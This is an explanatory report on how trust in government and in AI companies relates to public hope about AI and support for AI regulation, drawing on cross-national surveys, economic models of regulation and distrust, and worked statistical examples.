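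Answers to questions about AI governance don't always follow general trust in government. About 71% of Danes and 43% of Romanians had confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest, roughly as their general trust in it would suggest. But 47% of Romanians thought current laws and safeguards were adequate, compared with 36% of Danes. Both countries are subject to the EU's AI Act, so much stricter rules in Romania are unlikely to explain the difference, and perhaps Danes expect more of a regulator.

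In a 2024 European Union survey, 86% of Danes and 55% of Romanians had a positive view of robots and AI at work. One guess is that Danes trust their welfare state to look after them if a machine takes their job. If so, trust in institutions makes people more hopeful by making the consequences of AI less frightening, rather than by making the machines seem more reliable. No one has tested this in the two countries, and a difference between only two countries could have many other explanations.

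### Why the most trusting countries are not a guide to people

Across a larger number of countries, trust and hope appear to go together. Ipsos polled 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025, and its *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that an average of 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, puts Singapore at 81%, Indonesia at 76% and the United States at 31%, the lowest of any country surveyed. South-East Asian countries are also among the most optimistic about AI, while North Americans and Europeans are generally less excited and more nervous.

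People can be both excited and nervous about AI, however. On average, 52% of Ipsos' respondents said that products using AI made them excited and 53% said nervous, so at least a few said both. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by 2. When Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries to choose between mainly excited, mainly concerned and equally both, no more than three in ten in any country chose mainly excited. A country can therefore look enthusiastic in one survey and wary in another even if opinions there haven't changed.

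Even if countries with more trust in institutions were always more hopeful about AI, that would not show that people with more trust are more hopeful. Inferring a pattern among individuals from a pattern among countries is called the ecological fallacy. The invented figures below show how this inference can go wrong.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who trust the government | 80% | 30% |
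| Hopeful about AI, among those who trust it | 70% | 30% |
| Hopeful about AI, among those who do not | 80% | 40% |
| Hopeful about AI overall | 72% | 37% |

People in Country A are much more trusting and much more hopeful about AI than people in Country B. Within both countries, though, people who distrust the government are more hopeful than those who trust it. Something else about Country A, such as a booming economy, makes everybody there hopeful regardless of what they think of the government.

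*Conditional Values* found that among individuals in 20 countries, optimism about science is the best predictor of a favourable view of AI. Averages alone would suggest the opposite, because the other four countries in the study, Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, are as a group the least optimistic about science and the most favourable to AI (66% of those with an opinion). Within those four countries, the relationship was too uncertain to determine, and a model trained on the remaining countries did little better than chance at predicting opinions in any of them. Indonesia is one of the most trusting countries in the Ipsos data, so whatever connects trust with hope among Americans or Swedes may not apply there.

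Economic growth may well explain why trust in institutions and hope about AI rise together, without either causing the other. Ipsos found that the countries where people are most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where people most expect it to benefit their economy. People who have seen living standards rise quickly may give some of the credit to the government and some to new technology, and expect both to keep improving their lives.

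Income may matter too. Pew found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. People who have heard less may also have heard fewer alarming stories. But Singapore is one of the world's richest countries and the most trusting in the Ipsos survey, so income cannot be the whole explanation.

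Where criticising the government is risky, people may also tell surveys that they trust it when they do not. If the government is promoting AI, they may exaggerate their enthusiasm for AI too. A survey would then overstate both trust and hope. Nobody can correct for this with the published figures, which is one reason to treat comparisons between democracies and authoritarian states as especially weak evidence.

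Online surveys in poorer countries reach an unrepresentative part of the population. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerians in the KPMG–Melbourne survey were disproportionately urban and well educated. In that survey, differences between countries remained after controlling for age and education, so unrepresentative samples probably do not explain all of the enthusiasm for AI in emerging economies.

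### Hopeful experts who doubt the regulators

AI experts are the clearest example of people who are hopeful about AI without trusting institutions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for, or presented at, at least one of 21 AI conferences. Their results describe only those who replied, because there is no reliable count of all AI experts that could be used to adjust them.

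| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

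Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to have a positive impact, a gap of 39 percentage points. The two groups differed by only 9 points on confidence in the government and 4 points on confidence in companies. Among the experts, 76% expected to benefit from AI and 53% doubted that the government could regulate it, so at least 29% must have held both views. Most experts (56%) also worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far.

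This is roughly what one would expect if people rely on trust when they lack knowledge. Experts can judge the technology for themselves, so they need less reassurance from a regulator. But they also earn their living from AI, which gives them another reason to be hopeful. Where they work also seems to affect whom they trust. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence in AI companies, compared with 39% of those in business. The two groups held similar views of the government.

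The comparison shows that one group can be much more hopeful than another without being much more trusting. Among experts, though, those who trust the government might still be more hopeful than those who don't. Pew would have to publish expectations separately for experts with and without confidence in the regulators to settle this.

### Values that could explain both

Experts differ from the public in their values as well as in knowledge and pay. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme, most of whom already worked in computing. They measured four cultural values: individualism (the belief that people should look after themselves without interference from society), egalitarianism (a preference for more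 equality between groups), general aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism (discomfort with new technology and suspicion of the people who develop it). The students were about half a standard deviation less individualistic and less techno-sceptical than the public. They were also somewhat less averse to risk and somewhat more egalitarian.

Values like these could make trust in institutions and hope about AI go together even if neither affects the other. People who dislike interference in their lives may distrust the government for that reason, and may dislike AI because they expect officials and employers to use it to monitor them. Persuading them that the regulator is honest would not necessarily make them like AI more.

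O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested whether values matter with a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together in which researchers specify beforehand which variables may influence which others. The model fitted the public sample better when it allowed values to influence opinions of AI than when it did not. This is good evidence that values help to predict opinions of AI, but weaker evidence that they cause them, since a model in which opinions of AI influence values can fit equally well. The survey dates from spring 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, when many respondents had presumably given AI little thought.

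The study also found, three years before Pew did, that hope about AI had little relation to support for regulating it. On a five-point scale, the students supported the use of AI 1.17 points more strongly than the public, but the two groups' support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points. Members of the public who expected to benefit from AI were more supportive of using it, but their support for regulating it differed little from that of other people.

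Values probably cannot explain the whole connection between trust and hope. *Conditional Values* controlled for several values and for optimism about science, and still found that people with more confidence in institutions viewed AI more favourably in most countries. It may be impossible to separate values from trust completely, because the measures overlap. For example, one of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' four statements on techno-scepticism is that new technologies are more about profit than about improving people's lives. Anyone who agrees with that distrusts technology companies almost by definition, so controlling for techno-scepticism also removes some of the effect of trust.

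## Why might people who distrust their government still ask it to regulate?

Many Americans want more AI regulation from a government they doubt. Some economists have a theory under which this is sensible, because these people expect the government to do badly but expect companies without rules to do worse. Political scientists have often assumed instead that people who distrust the government want it to do less, which would make these Americans' views hard to explain.

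### Support that depends on trust

In *Why Trust Matters*, the political scientist Marc Hetherington sought to explain why American policy had moved to the right since the 1960s when the public had not. He argued that Americans had lost faith in the federal government, which has to deliver most progressive policies. They still liked many of the aims but no longer believed the government would achieve them.

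The argument is that most people cannot check how a proposal would work, so they judge it partly by who would run it. If they think officials are dishonest or incompetent, they expect less benefit from the proposal and oppose it when it would require them to give something up. People who give up nothing for a policy lose little if it fails, so trust should matter less to them.

The sacrifice can be of principle rather than money. In an interview with Sides (2015), Hetherington and his co-author Thomas Rudolph gave the Iraq war as an example. Liberals who trusted the government under George W. Bush were much more likely than other liberals to support the war. Conservatives already favoured military action, so they sacrificed no principles by supporting it. *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts* similarly found that trust raised support for tax cuts, but only among liberals.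 If trust simply made people want a bigger government, it should have lowered support for tax cuts.

Fuel taxes are a clearer case of sacrifice, because drivers pay them at the pump. Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* reports that three in four Europeans accept that climate change is real and dangerous, while roughly one in three would back higher taxes on fossil fuels. So at least four in ten Europeans accept the danger but don't support higher taxes. People in countries with high political trust, such as Sweden, are more open to high fuel taxes.

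Comparisons between countries cannot show that trust makes the difference, but an experiment in Britain comes closer. In *When Will People Pay to Pollute?*, Fairbrother (2017) asked people how willing they would be to pay higher taxes to protect the environment, with or without a promise that the government would reduce other taxes. The promise made people much more willing to pay, but distrust seemed to undo much of its effect. This makes sense, since a promised tax cut is worth nothing to someone who thinks politicians will break the promise.

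Other experiments give less support to Hetherington's theory. *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?* (Peyton 2020) reports three survey experiments that used information about political corruption to change people's trust. Trust rose a great deal, but support for redistribution changed about as little as it did in two placebo experiments. Earlier support for the theory came mainly from regressions on national surveys, in which people who like active government may also be the ones who trust it. *Does political trust matter?* (Devine 2023) reviews the wider literature and finds a robust relationship between trust and what people want from politics, but the studies rely heavily on surveys that measure both at the same time.

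The British result and Peyton's may both be right. Fairbrother's respondents had to decide whether to believe a particular promise, while Peyton raised trust without linking it to any promise. Perhaps distrust matters most when a policy depends on a promise that officials could break. Neither researcher studied regulation, where the government mostly tells companies what to do and asks little of the public.

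### Distrust as a reason for rules

People in countries with bad governments often want more government intervention. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) tries to explain this with a mathematical model of a society deciding whether to require permission to open a business.

In the model, families first choose whether to raise civic or uncivic children. As adults, these children learn how much they would produce if they ran a business, which can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Uncivic owners also harm other people, for instance by polluting or selling dangerous goods. The harm from each uncivic business, *e*, is greater than 1.

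Everyone then votes on whether businesses should need an official's permission to open. The officials come from the same population, so they are as honest as everyone else. Civic officials refuse all applicants, because they cannot tell which ones are harmful. Uncivic officials sell permission for a bribe. Only uncivic owners pay, and only if they would produce more than the bribe costs. The most profitable bribe is ½, which half of the uncivic owners can afford.

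If α is the share of people who are civic, society's average gain is

without regulation: ½ − (1 − α)e

with regulation: ½(1 − α)² × (¾ − e)

Without regulation, everybody opens a business and produces ½ on average, but the uncivic ones do harm. With regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official and can afford the bribe. The owners who can afford it produce ¾ on average. (The first formula leaves out a tiny productivity bonus that the model gives to civic owners.)

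Suppose *e* is 1.5. If nobody is civic, society loses 1 per person without regulation and only 0.375 with it. Regulation is worth having in this case even though every official is corrupt, because the bribe keeps half of the harmful businesses from opening. If everyone is civic, society gains 0.5 per person without regulation and nothing with it. Voters stop wanting regulation once about 63% of people are civic.

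The vote also affects how families raise their children. Under regulation, uncivic people can take bribes and buy permission, so parents have a reason to raise uncivic children. Without regulation, the bonus makes civic people slightly better off. Society therefore settles into one of two stable outcomes, in which either everyone is civic and there is no regulation, or everyone is uncivic and there is a lot of it. People in the uncivic society want even more regulation, because stopping all private business would cut the loss from 0.375 to zero. Pinotti (2009), in *Trust and Regulation*, built a similar model in which rules on opening a business limit the harm from uncivic producers but also hold back everyone else.

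The model's assumptions favor regulation. Since *e* is greater than 1, the harm from any uncivic business exceeds the output of even the best business. Officials in the model can take bribes and keep good businesses out, but they cannot make a harmful business more harmful. A real AI regulator could make a dangerous system more harmful by certifying it and persuading people to rely on it.

### Countries, individuals and the end of communism

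Aghion and colleagues compared 57 countries and found, as expected, that those with more distrust had more regulation. They measured distrust by the share of people who say you need to be very careful in dealing with others, and regulation by the number of official steps needed to open a business. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in steps between countries. After controlling for income, education and population, a country with 30 percentage points more distrust would have roughly one and a half times as many steps.

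The correlation between distrust and regulation disappears when the sample contains only poor countries. It could also have a historical cause. Countries with legal systems of French origin tend to have both less trust and more regulation, and Aghion and colleagues had no good way to separate the effects of law from those of trust. Their measure of regulation is also very different from safety testing, since a country can let a bakery register in a day and still take years to check a drug.

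Surveys of individuals come closer to the question about AI, because they record both what people want and whom they distrust. In the World Values Survey, respondents rated on a ten-point scale whether people should take more responsibility for themselves or the government should take more. People who distrusted major companies scored 0.20 points closer to the government end than others in the same country. People who distrusted civil servants scored 0.03 points closer, which is indistinguishable from zero. If Hetherington's theory applied here, they should have wanted the government to do less. But 0.20 points is a small difference, and the question is as much about welfare as about regulation.

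Aghion and colleagues treated the end of communism as something like a natural experiment, because state control fell suddenly in countries where people already distrusted each other. Their model predicts that corruption will rise, people will demand more state control, and trust will then fall further. In a 2006 survey of 28 post-communist countries, 81% of households said that corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought accepting a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more in post-communist countries than in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Support for government ownership of business also grew more, but the difference was only about half a point on a ten-point scale, and the statistical evidence for it is weak.

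The evidence on trust is mixed. Distrust of civil servants rose by over 12 points more in these countries than in the OECD. Distrust of other people, which is central to the model, rose by only 2.5 points more, and that difference could be due to chance. Aghion and colleagues therefore overstate their findings when they say they confirm all of the model's predictions for these countries. The 1990s also brought falling output and rising inequality. Support for state control still grew after the analysis adjusted for measures of these, but such measures are unlikely to capture everything people lived through.

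In the 2006 survey, people who distrusted their government were 3.2 percentage points more likely than those who trusted it to say that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market economy, even though the same government would presumably have done the planning. The difference was larger, 7.8 points, between people who distrusted foreign companies and those who trusted them.

### Rules and taxes

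Distrust might increase demand for rules but reduce support for taxes, so Hetherington and Aghion could both be right. Harring and Lapuente (2016) tested this in *Cooperation or Punishment* with about 37,000 people in 37 countries. They asked whether people would accept higher taxes to prevent pollution and whether the government should reduce pollution. They also built an index of trust in the police, the justice system and the civil service.

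Each additional point on the index multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer about the tax by 1.46. If 50% of one group accepted the tax, about 59% of a similar group one point higher would accept it. For the statement about the government reducing pollution, each additional point multiplied the odds by 0.84, so 50% would become about 46%. In both cases, trust in public institutions made more difference than trust in other people.

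The full statement was that the government should reduce pollution "but it should not cost me any money", so people could agree with it because they wanted regulation or because they refused to pay. People on the left were more willing to pay the tax than people in the political centre, but less likely to agree with the statement. This would be odd if the statement measured support for regulation, and it suggests that many respondents noticed the second half. The study is therefore good evidence that distrustful people resist environmental taxes, but poor evidence that they want more regulation.

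Harring and Lapuente also offer a less flattering reason why distrustful people might want strict rules. In some laboratory cooperation games, players punish others who have cooperated, and they do this more in places such as Athens than in places such as Copenhagen. People who expect to gain little from business might likewise support rules because they hurt everyone, including honest firms. A survey could test this by asking about an AI rule that would be expensive for companies and prevent no harm. People who want protection should reject such a rule, but those who want to punish companies might not. Harring and Lapuente did not measure motives, so their results cannot distinguish between these two.

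### When a bad regulator is better than none

Carl, an invented neighbour of Ruth the pharmacist, thinks the government botches half the rules it makes. He also expects careless AI companies to cost him $100 a year through fraud, leaked data and wrongly refused loans. A rule that worked would prevent 80% of this loss. Any rule would cost him $10 a year in higher prices, and a botched one would prevent nothing and cost him another $20.

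Carl thinks the rule is as likely to fail as to succeed. If it works, he loses $30, of which $20 is from the remaining harm and $10 is from higher prices. If it fails, he loses $130. The average is $80, which is less than the $100 he would lose with no rule, so he should support the rule despite those odds.

More generally, he should prefer the rule when

p × s × H > c + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the chance that the rule works, s is the share of harm it would prevent if it works, H is the harm he expects from companies without it, c is what any rule costs him, and b is the extra cost of a botched one. General trust in government and regulatory confidence should both affect p. Trust in companies affects H. The table changes these numbers but keeps s at 80% and b at $20.

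| Carl's beliefs | Harm without the rule | Chance the rule works | Cost of any rule to Carl | Average loss with the rule | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | 50% | $10 | $80 | Rule |
| He trusts companies more | $40 | 50% | $10 | $44 | No rule |
| He trusts the government less | $100 | 20% | $10 | $110 | No rule |
| The rule costs him more | $100 | 50% | $40 | $110 | No rule |
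| He trusts both less | $200 | 25% | $10 | $185 | Rule |

In the last row, Carl thinks that three rules in four will fail, but he still wants one because he expects so much harm without it. From the starting point, he would change his mind if he expected less than $50 of harm from companies, if the chance of success fell below 30%, if any rule cost him more than $30, or if a botched rule did more than $60 of extra damage. That last case deserves more attention than it gets in *Regulation and Distrust*, where the model's corrupt officials still reduce the total harm.

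The calculation also implies that trust in government should matter most to people who distrust companies, because they think there is more harm for a successful rule to prevent. At the starting point, a 10-point increase in the chance of success is worth $10 to Carl. If he expected $200 of harm from companies, the same increase would be worth $18, and if he expected $40, it would be worth only about $5.

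Few studies have looked at trust in this way. In *Trust and Democracy*, Devine (2026) notes that existing arguments about trust and policy support lead to "conflicting and contradictory expectations", and lists comparisons of trust among the topics that still need research.

### Predictions for AI

Applied to AI, the theories make opposite predictions about people who trust both the government and AI companies, and about people who distrust both. *Regulation and Distrust* uses a model with only one level of honesty for everybody, but its survey results suggest that distrust of companies is the main influence on support for regulation, so the table treats it that way.

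| Trust in government | Trust in AI companies | Support for AI rules: Hetherington | Support for AI rules: Aghion and colleagues | Support for AI rules: Carl's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Low | In between |
| High | Low | High | High | Highest |
| Low | High | Low | Low | Lowest |
| Low | Low | Low | High | In between |

Pew's February 2026 figures imply that at least 26% of Americans were in the bottom row, with little or no confidence in either their government or the companies to handle AI well. By Carl's reasoning, their support for a rule should depend on whether they think a reckless company or an incompetent regulator would do more damage.

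Americans who trust the government more also tend to trust AI companies more, so they probably think that rules work better but also expect less harm from companies. The first belief raises support for regulation and the second lowers it, so the two could cancel out, and a survey that measured only trust in government could easily miss both effects. To test this, researchers would have to compare people with similar trust in companies but different trust in government, as some surveys on AI have done.

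Hetherington's theory also predicts that trust in government matters more when people think a policy requires them to sacrifice something. Developers seem to pay for outside testing and licensing, so even people who distrust the government can support these rules without feeling they are giving anything up. Trust should matter more if a slowdown would delay a medical treatment, or if a rule would make a chatbot more expensive. It should also matter more among Americans who dislike regulation in principle, because for them any new rule is a sacrifice. The effect depends on whether people notice the sacrifice. Companies may pass the cost of testing on to their customers, and an advertising campaign that told voters so could make trust in government matter more than it does now.

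Support for regulation could also depend on which part of government people have in mind. Hetherington and Rudolph found that Americans trusted individual agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, much more than "the government in Washington". A proposal for a specialist AI agency might therefore win over people with low general trust in government, if they think of it as an agency rather than as Washington. The effect of trust may also depend on which issues are in the news. Hetherington and Husser (2012) found in *How Trust Matters* that trust shaped different policy preferences after the September 11 attacks turned attention to foreign affairs. If Americans come to judge their government by how it handles AI, their trust in it may have more influence on which AI rules they support.

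## Does trust in government predict support for AI regulation?

Americans who trust governments are somewhat more supportive than others of slowing AI down or banning its most advanced forms, but only when researchers control for trust in AI companies and AI systems. Without those controls, the correlation is close to zero or negative. In a larger survey of seven countries, people who trusted their government were barely more likely than others to agree that AI requires regulation. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the surveys measured different kinds of trust and asked about different kinds of rules.

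### The American survey

Bullock and colleagues ran the most detailed test, surveying 1,099 American adults in mid-2023. Interpreting their results depends heavily on how they measured trust in government, which was the average of three items on a scale from 1 to 7. The first item asked how far respondents trusted "governments" as one of the many parts of AI systems. The second asked whether governments have the power to enforce regulations on AI development effectively, and the third asked whether they have the power to regulate it at all.

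Only the first item is plainly about trust, and Americans gave it an average of 3.1, below the midpoint. The other two averaged 4.8. The typical respondent apparently thought that governments could regulate AI but did not trust them much. No item mentioned the American government, so some people may have been thinking of the EU or China.

The measure of trust in AI companies also had three items: general trust in the companies, whether the creators of large language models put safety before profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. The measure of trust in AI systems was the average of trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI.

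Bullock and colleagues then added predictors to their regressions in steps. Demographics, politics and exposure to AI explained 8% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 6% for bans. Adding the three kinds of trust raised these figures to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%. The table gives standardised coefficients from the second and third steps.

| Predictor | Slowdown, without risk | Bans, without risk | Slowdown, with risk | Bans, with risk |
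|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (index) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | 0.49 | 0.59 |

All of these estimates except the 0.05 are distinguishable from zero. One standard deviation more trust in government (1.56 points on the index) is associated with about a third of a point more support for a slowdown, a modest difference. The association with perceived risk is about three times as strong as the association with trust in government for a slowdown, and about five times as strong for bans. One standard deviation more perceived risk is associated with almost a full point more support for bans.

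The signs of the coefficients fit the reasoning of Carl, the invented neighbour who weighed the risk of a botched rule against the risk of reckless companies. Someone one standard deviation above average in trust in government and one below in trust in companies should be about half a standard deviation above average in support for a slowdown. Someone with the opposite combination should be about as far below average, and people who trust both or neither should be near the middle. But Carl's reasoning also implies that trust in government matters most among people who distrust companies. These regressions can't test that because they assume it matters equally for everyone. The survey data are public, so anyone could test it by adding an interaction between the two kinds of trust.

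### How the sign changes

Without controls, trust in government seems to have either the opposite relation to support for regulation or none. The single trust question correlates at −0.28 with support for a slowdown, so people who trust the government more tend to support a slowdown less. The index correlates at −0.05, which is too close to zero to be meaningful.

This is because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust AI companies see less need for a slowdown. A hypothetical group of 600 people shows how the two tendencies can cancel out.

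| Share who support a slowdown | Trust companies | Distrust companies | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust government | 45% of 200 people | 75% of 100 people | 55% of 300 people |
| Distrust government | 35% of 100 people | 65% of 200 people | 55% of 300 people |

Among both people who trust companies and people who distrust them, those who trust the government are 10 points more likely to support a slowdown (first two columns). The difference disappears when the two groups are combined (last column), because people who trust companies are less likely to support a slowdown, and two-thirds of the people who trust the government also trust companies, compared with one-third of those who distrust it.

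The same thing can be worked out for the real survey. With two predictors, the standardised coefficient of the first is

b₁ = (r₁ᵧ − r₁₂ × r₂ᵧ) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ᵧ is the correlation of trust in government with support for a slowdown (−0.05 for the index), r₂ᵧ is the correlation of trust in companies with that support (−0.41), and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two kinds of trust (0.50). So

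b₁ = (−0.05 − 0.50 × −0.41) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.155 / 0.75 ≈ 0.21

People one standard deviation above average in trust in government are, on average, half a standard deviation above average in trust in companies. That alone should put their support for a slowdown 0.205 standard deviations below average. Their support is only 0.05 below average, so something about trust in government must be offsetting the other 0.155. This 0.155 has to be divided by 0.75 because trust in government shares a quarter of its variation with trust in companies, and only the remaining three-quarters can show theGET separate effect of trust in government.

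Adding trust in AI systems to the calculation gives 0.23, the same as the published coefficient. Age, income, politics and the other controls therefore contribute almost nothing to the change of sign.

Both the correlation and the coefficient are correct, but they have different uses. A politician who wants to know whether voters who trust governments will support a slowdown needs the correlation, because those voters also tend to trust companies. The coefficient is useful for predicting what would happen if people came to trust governments more while their opinion of the companies stayed the same. It is only a guide, because it was not estimated from changes in anyone's trust.

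### Trust, or belief in governments' power?

Bullock and colleagues worried that the index measured more than trust, so they reran the regressions with only the single trust question. The coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.09 for a slowdown and from 0.20 to 0.09 for bans. Both coefficients were still positive and statistically significant, but each had fallen by more than half, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown coefficient runs from about 0.01 to 0.17.

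The two items on governments' power seem to account for most of the difference. Because the index is a simple average, we can use the published correlations and standard deviations to separate these two items from the trust question. Combined, they correlate at only about 0.32 with the trust question. They correlate at about +0.07 with support for a slowdown, while the trust question correlates at −0.28. With trust in companies held fixed, the estimate is about 0.21 for the power items and about zero for the trust question. The estimate for the trust question becomes positive only when trust in AI systems is also held fixed.

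So the American result mostly reflects confidence that governments are able to regulate AI. People with that confidence have more reason to support regulation, since there is little point in asking for a rule that nobody could enforce. But this isn't what most people would call trusting the government. Someone who thinks Washington could easily control the AI companies, but never will because the companies have bought the government, would score high on two of the three items.

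Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, may account for part of the result. The enforcement item and all the items on perceived risk and bans are agree-or-disagree statements, so this habit could create a positive relation between the government index and support for bans. It might also explain why the coefficients for trust in government in the table fall once perceived risk is held fixed. The fall implies that, among people with the same level of trust in companies and the same level of trust in AI systems, those who score higher on the government index expect slightly more harm from AI, although one would expect trust in a regulator to reassure them.

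Still, a habit of agreeing with survey statements is unlikely to be the main explanation. The habit should distort the slowdown score less than the ban score, because one of the three slowdown items is a reverse-scored statement against regulation. Yet the coefficient for trust in government is slightly larger for the slowdown score than for the ban score.

### Seven countries

Two and a half years later, Lundgren and Tallberg got a different answer. They asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.28 on a seven-point scale. By country, it ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, and was 5.40 in the United States.

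People with high trust in their national government scored 0.12 points higher on support for AI regulation than people with low trust, after controls for country, demographics, ideology, knowledge of AI, perceived risk and trust in technology firms. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.28, so the true difference could be zero. By comparison, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity, and people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly scored 0.26 points higher than those who did not.

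About 39% of the sample failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources, and careless answers can hide a real relation. But the comparison on perceived risk included the same respondents and still showed a clear difference. If trust in government had mattered nearly as much, its effect would have shown up too.

In the seven-country survey, trust in government had a correlation of 0.06 with agreement that AI requires regulation, and controlling for trust in companies barely changes this. Trust in companies had a correlation of 0.04 with the same agreement and 0.44 with trust in government, so the formula gives a coefficient of about 0.05 for trust in government. In the American survey, trust in companies went with much less support for a slowdown, which could hide a positive relationship between trust in government and that support.

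The wording probably explains this. The burden of a slowdown would fall mostly on AI companies, so people who trust them have a reason to oppose it. "AI requires regulation" is much vaguer. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their own plans for regulation, so a person can trust them completely and still agree with the statement. Someone who distrusts the government can also agree, imagining that an international body or an industry association would write the rules.

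### Who writes the rules

Trust in government seems to matter when people choose who should make the rules for AI. The evidence comes from the conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, in which people chose between invented proposals for regulating AI. The table shows how much each feature of a proposal changed the chance that respondents chose it, in percentage points.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than firms | International rather than national |
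|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

\* Too small to distinguish from zero.

Safety matters to respondents about four times as much as who makes the rules. With the three effects combined, respondents would be expected to choose a safety proposal from governments working internationally about 59% of the time, and an innovation proposal from firms working nationally about 41% of the time. The preference for safety was similar for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The preference for government over firms was 4.6 points in policing, 3.4 in war and 0.6 in the workplace, the last of which is indistinguishable from zero.

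The overall preference for government is fragile. It was 4.0 points stronger in the second set of questions respondents saw, and 2.9 points stronger in the third, than in the first. Since the average across all three was 2.9 points, the preference in the first set must have been very small, perhaps half a point. Respondents may have needed practice to notice this feature, or the earlier questions may have given them an opinion they did not already have. The preference for safety did not depend on the order in this way.

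Lundgren and Tallberg divided respondents at the median of trust in their national government. The more trusting half had a stronger preference for government over technology firms. When they divided respondents by trust in technology companies, the more trusting half had a weaker preference for government, but still slightly preferred it to the firms. People with more trust in the United Nations were slightly more supportive of international rules. These results suggest that trust affects whom people want in charge more than whether they want rules.

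These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main experiment. Lundgren and Tallberg registered eight hypotheses before the survey, and none was about trust. They describe the trust comparisons as exploratory and warn that they made several, which makes a chance finding more likely. The regression on general support for regulation was also exploratory, so the lack of a relation there should be treated with the same caution. The trust questions came after the experiment, and people who had just chosen government repeatedly might well report a little more confidence in it.

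Other differences between the two halves could also produce the pattern. Chinese respondents preferred government to firms by 10.5 points, far more than respondents from any other country. If Lundgren and Tallberg used one median for the whole sample, and the more trusting half contained many Chinese people, some of the difference between the halves would be a difference between China and Brazil. Education and income may also matter. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred government 8.6 points more strongly than people with none of these, perhaps because they trust the government more, but perhaps also because they know more about what regulators do.

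### How much the two surveys disagree

Lundgren and Tallberg used a single trust question, on confidence in the respondent's own government, and held perceived risk fixed. A fair comparison has to use the single trust question from the American survey and also hold perceived risk fixed, which gives a coefficient of 0.08 for a slowdown. If the high-trust and low-trust groups in the seven countries were about two standard deviations apart, which is a guess, that coefficient would produce a difference of about 0.26 points between them, just inside the confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.28. The index, with a coefficient of 0.16, would produce a difference of about 0.52 points, well outside the interval.

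Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the index. When both surveys measure trust in roughly the same way, their results are consistent with a small positive relation, though the seven-country results are also consistent with no relation.

The controls still differ. In the American data, the trust question has a positive coefficient only when trust in AI systems is held fixed. Lundgren and Tallberg did not hold it fixed, so they might have missed a similar small positive relation. Whether they should have is debatable. If trusting the government makes people trust AI systems, and that makes them want fewer rules, then holding trust in AI fixed removes part of the effect of trust in government from the estimate.

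The relation could also differ by country. The seven-country figure is an average, so it could combine a positive relation in one country with a negative one in another. People who trust their government may adopt its policy, so trust should have a different effect where the government wants to slow AI down than where it wants to speed it up. The effect could also change over time within a country. The American survey took place under Joe Biden and the seven-country survey under Donald Trump, so different Americans may have trusted the government in each. Estimates for only the American respondents in the seven-country survey would help separate the effect of country from the effect of wording.

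### Evidence from Germany

The best German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), did not measure trust in government, but it provides useful context. It analysed telephone interviews from June 2023 with a probability sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and over. Neither of the other two surveys used a probability sample. About 90% of respondents in the German study wanted legal requirements for AI.

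The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the few others that directly help predict it. A computer searched for the arrows that best fitted the data, under restrictions such as not allowing an arrow from opinions about AI to a person's age or voting intention. The method shows which opinions are directly connected and which are connected only through a third, but an arrow doesn't prove that one opinion caused another.

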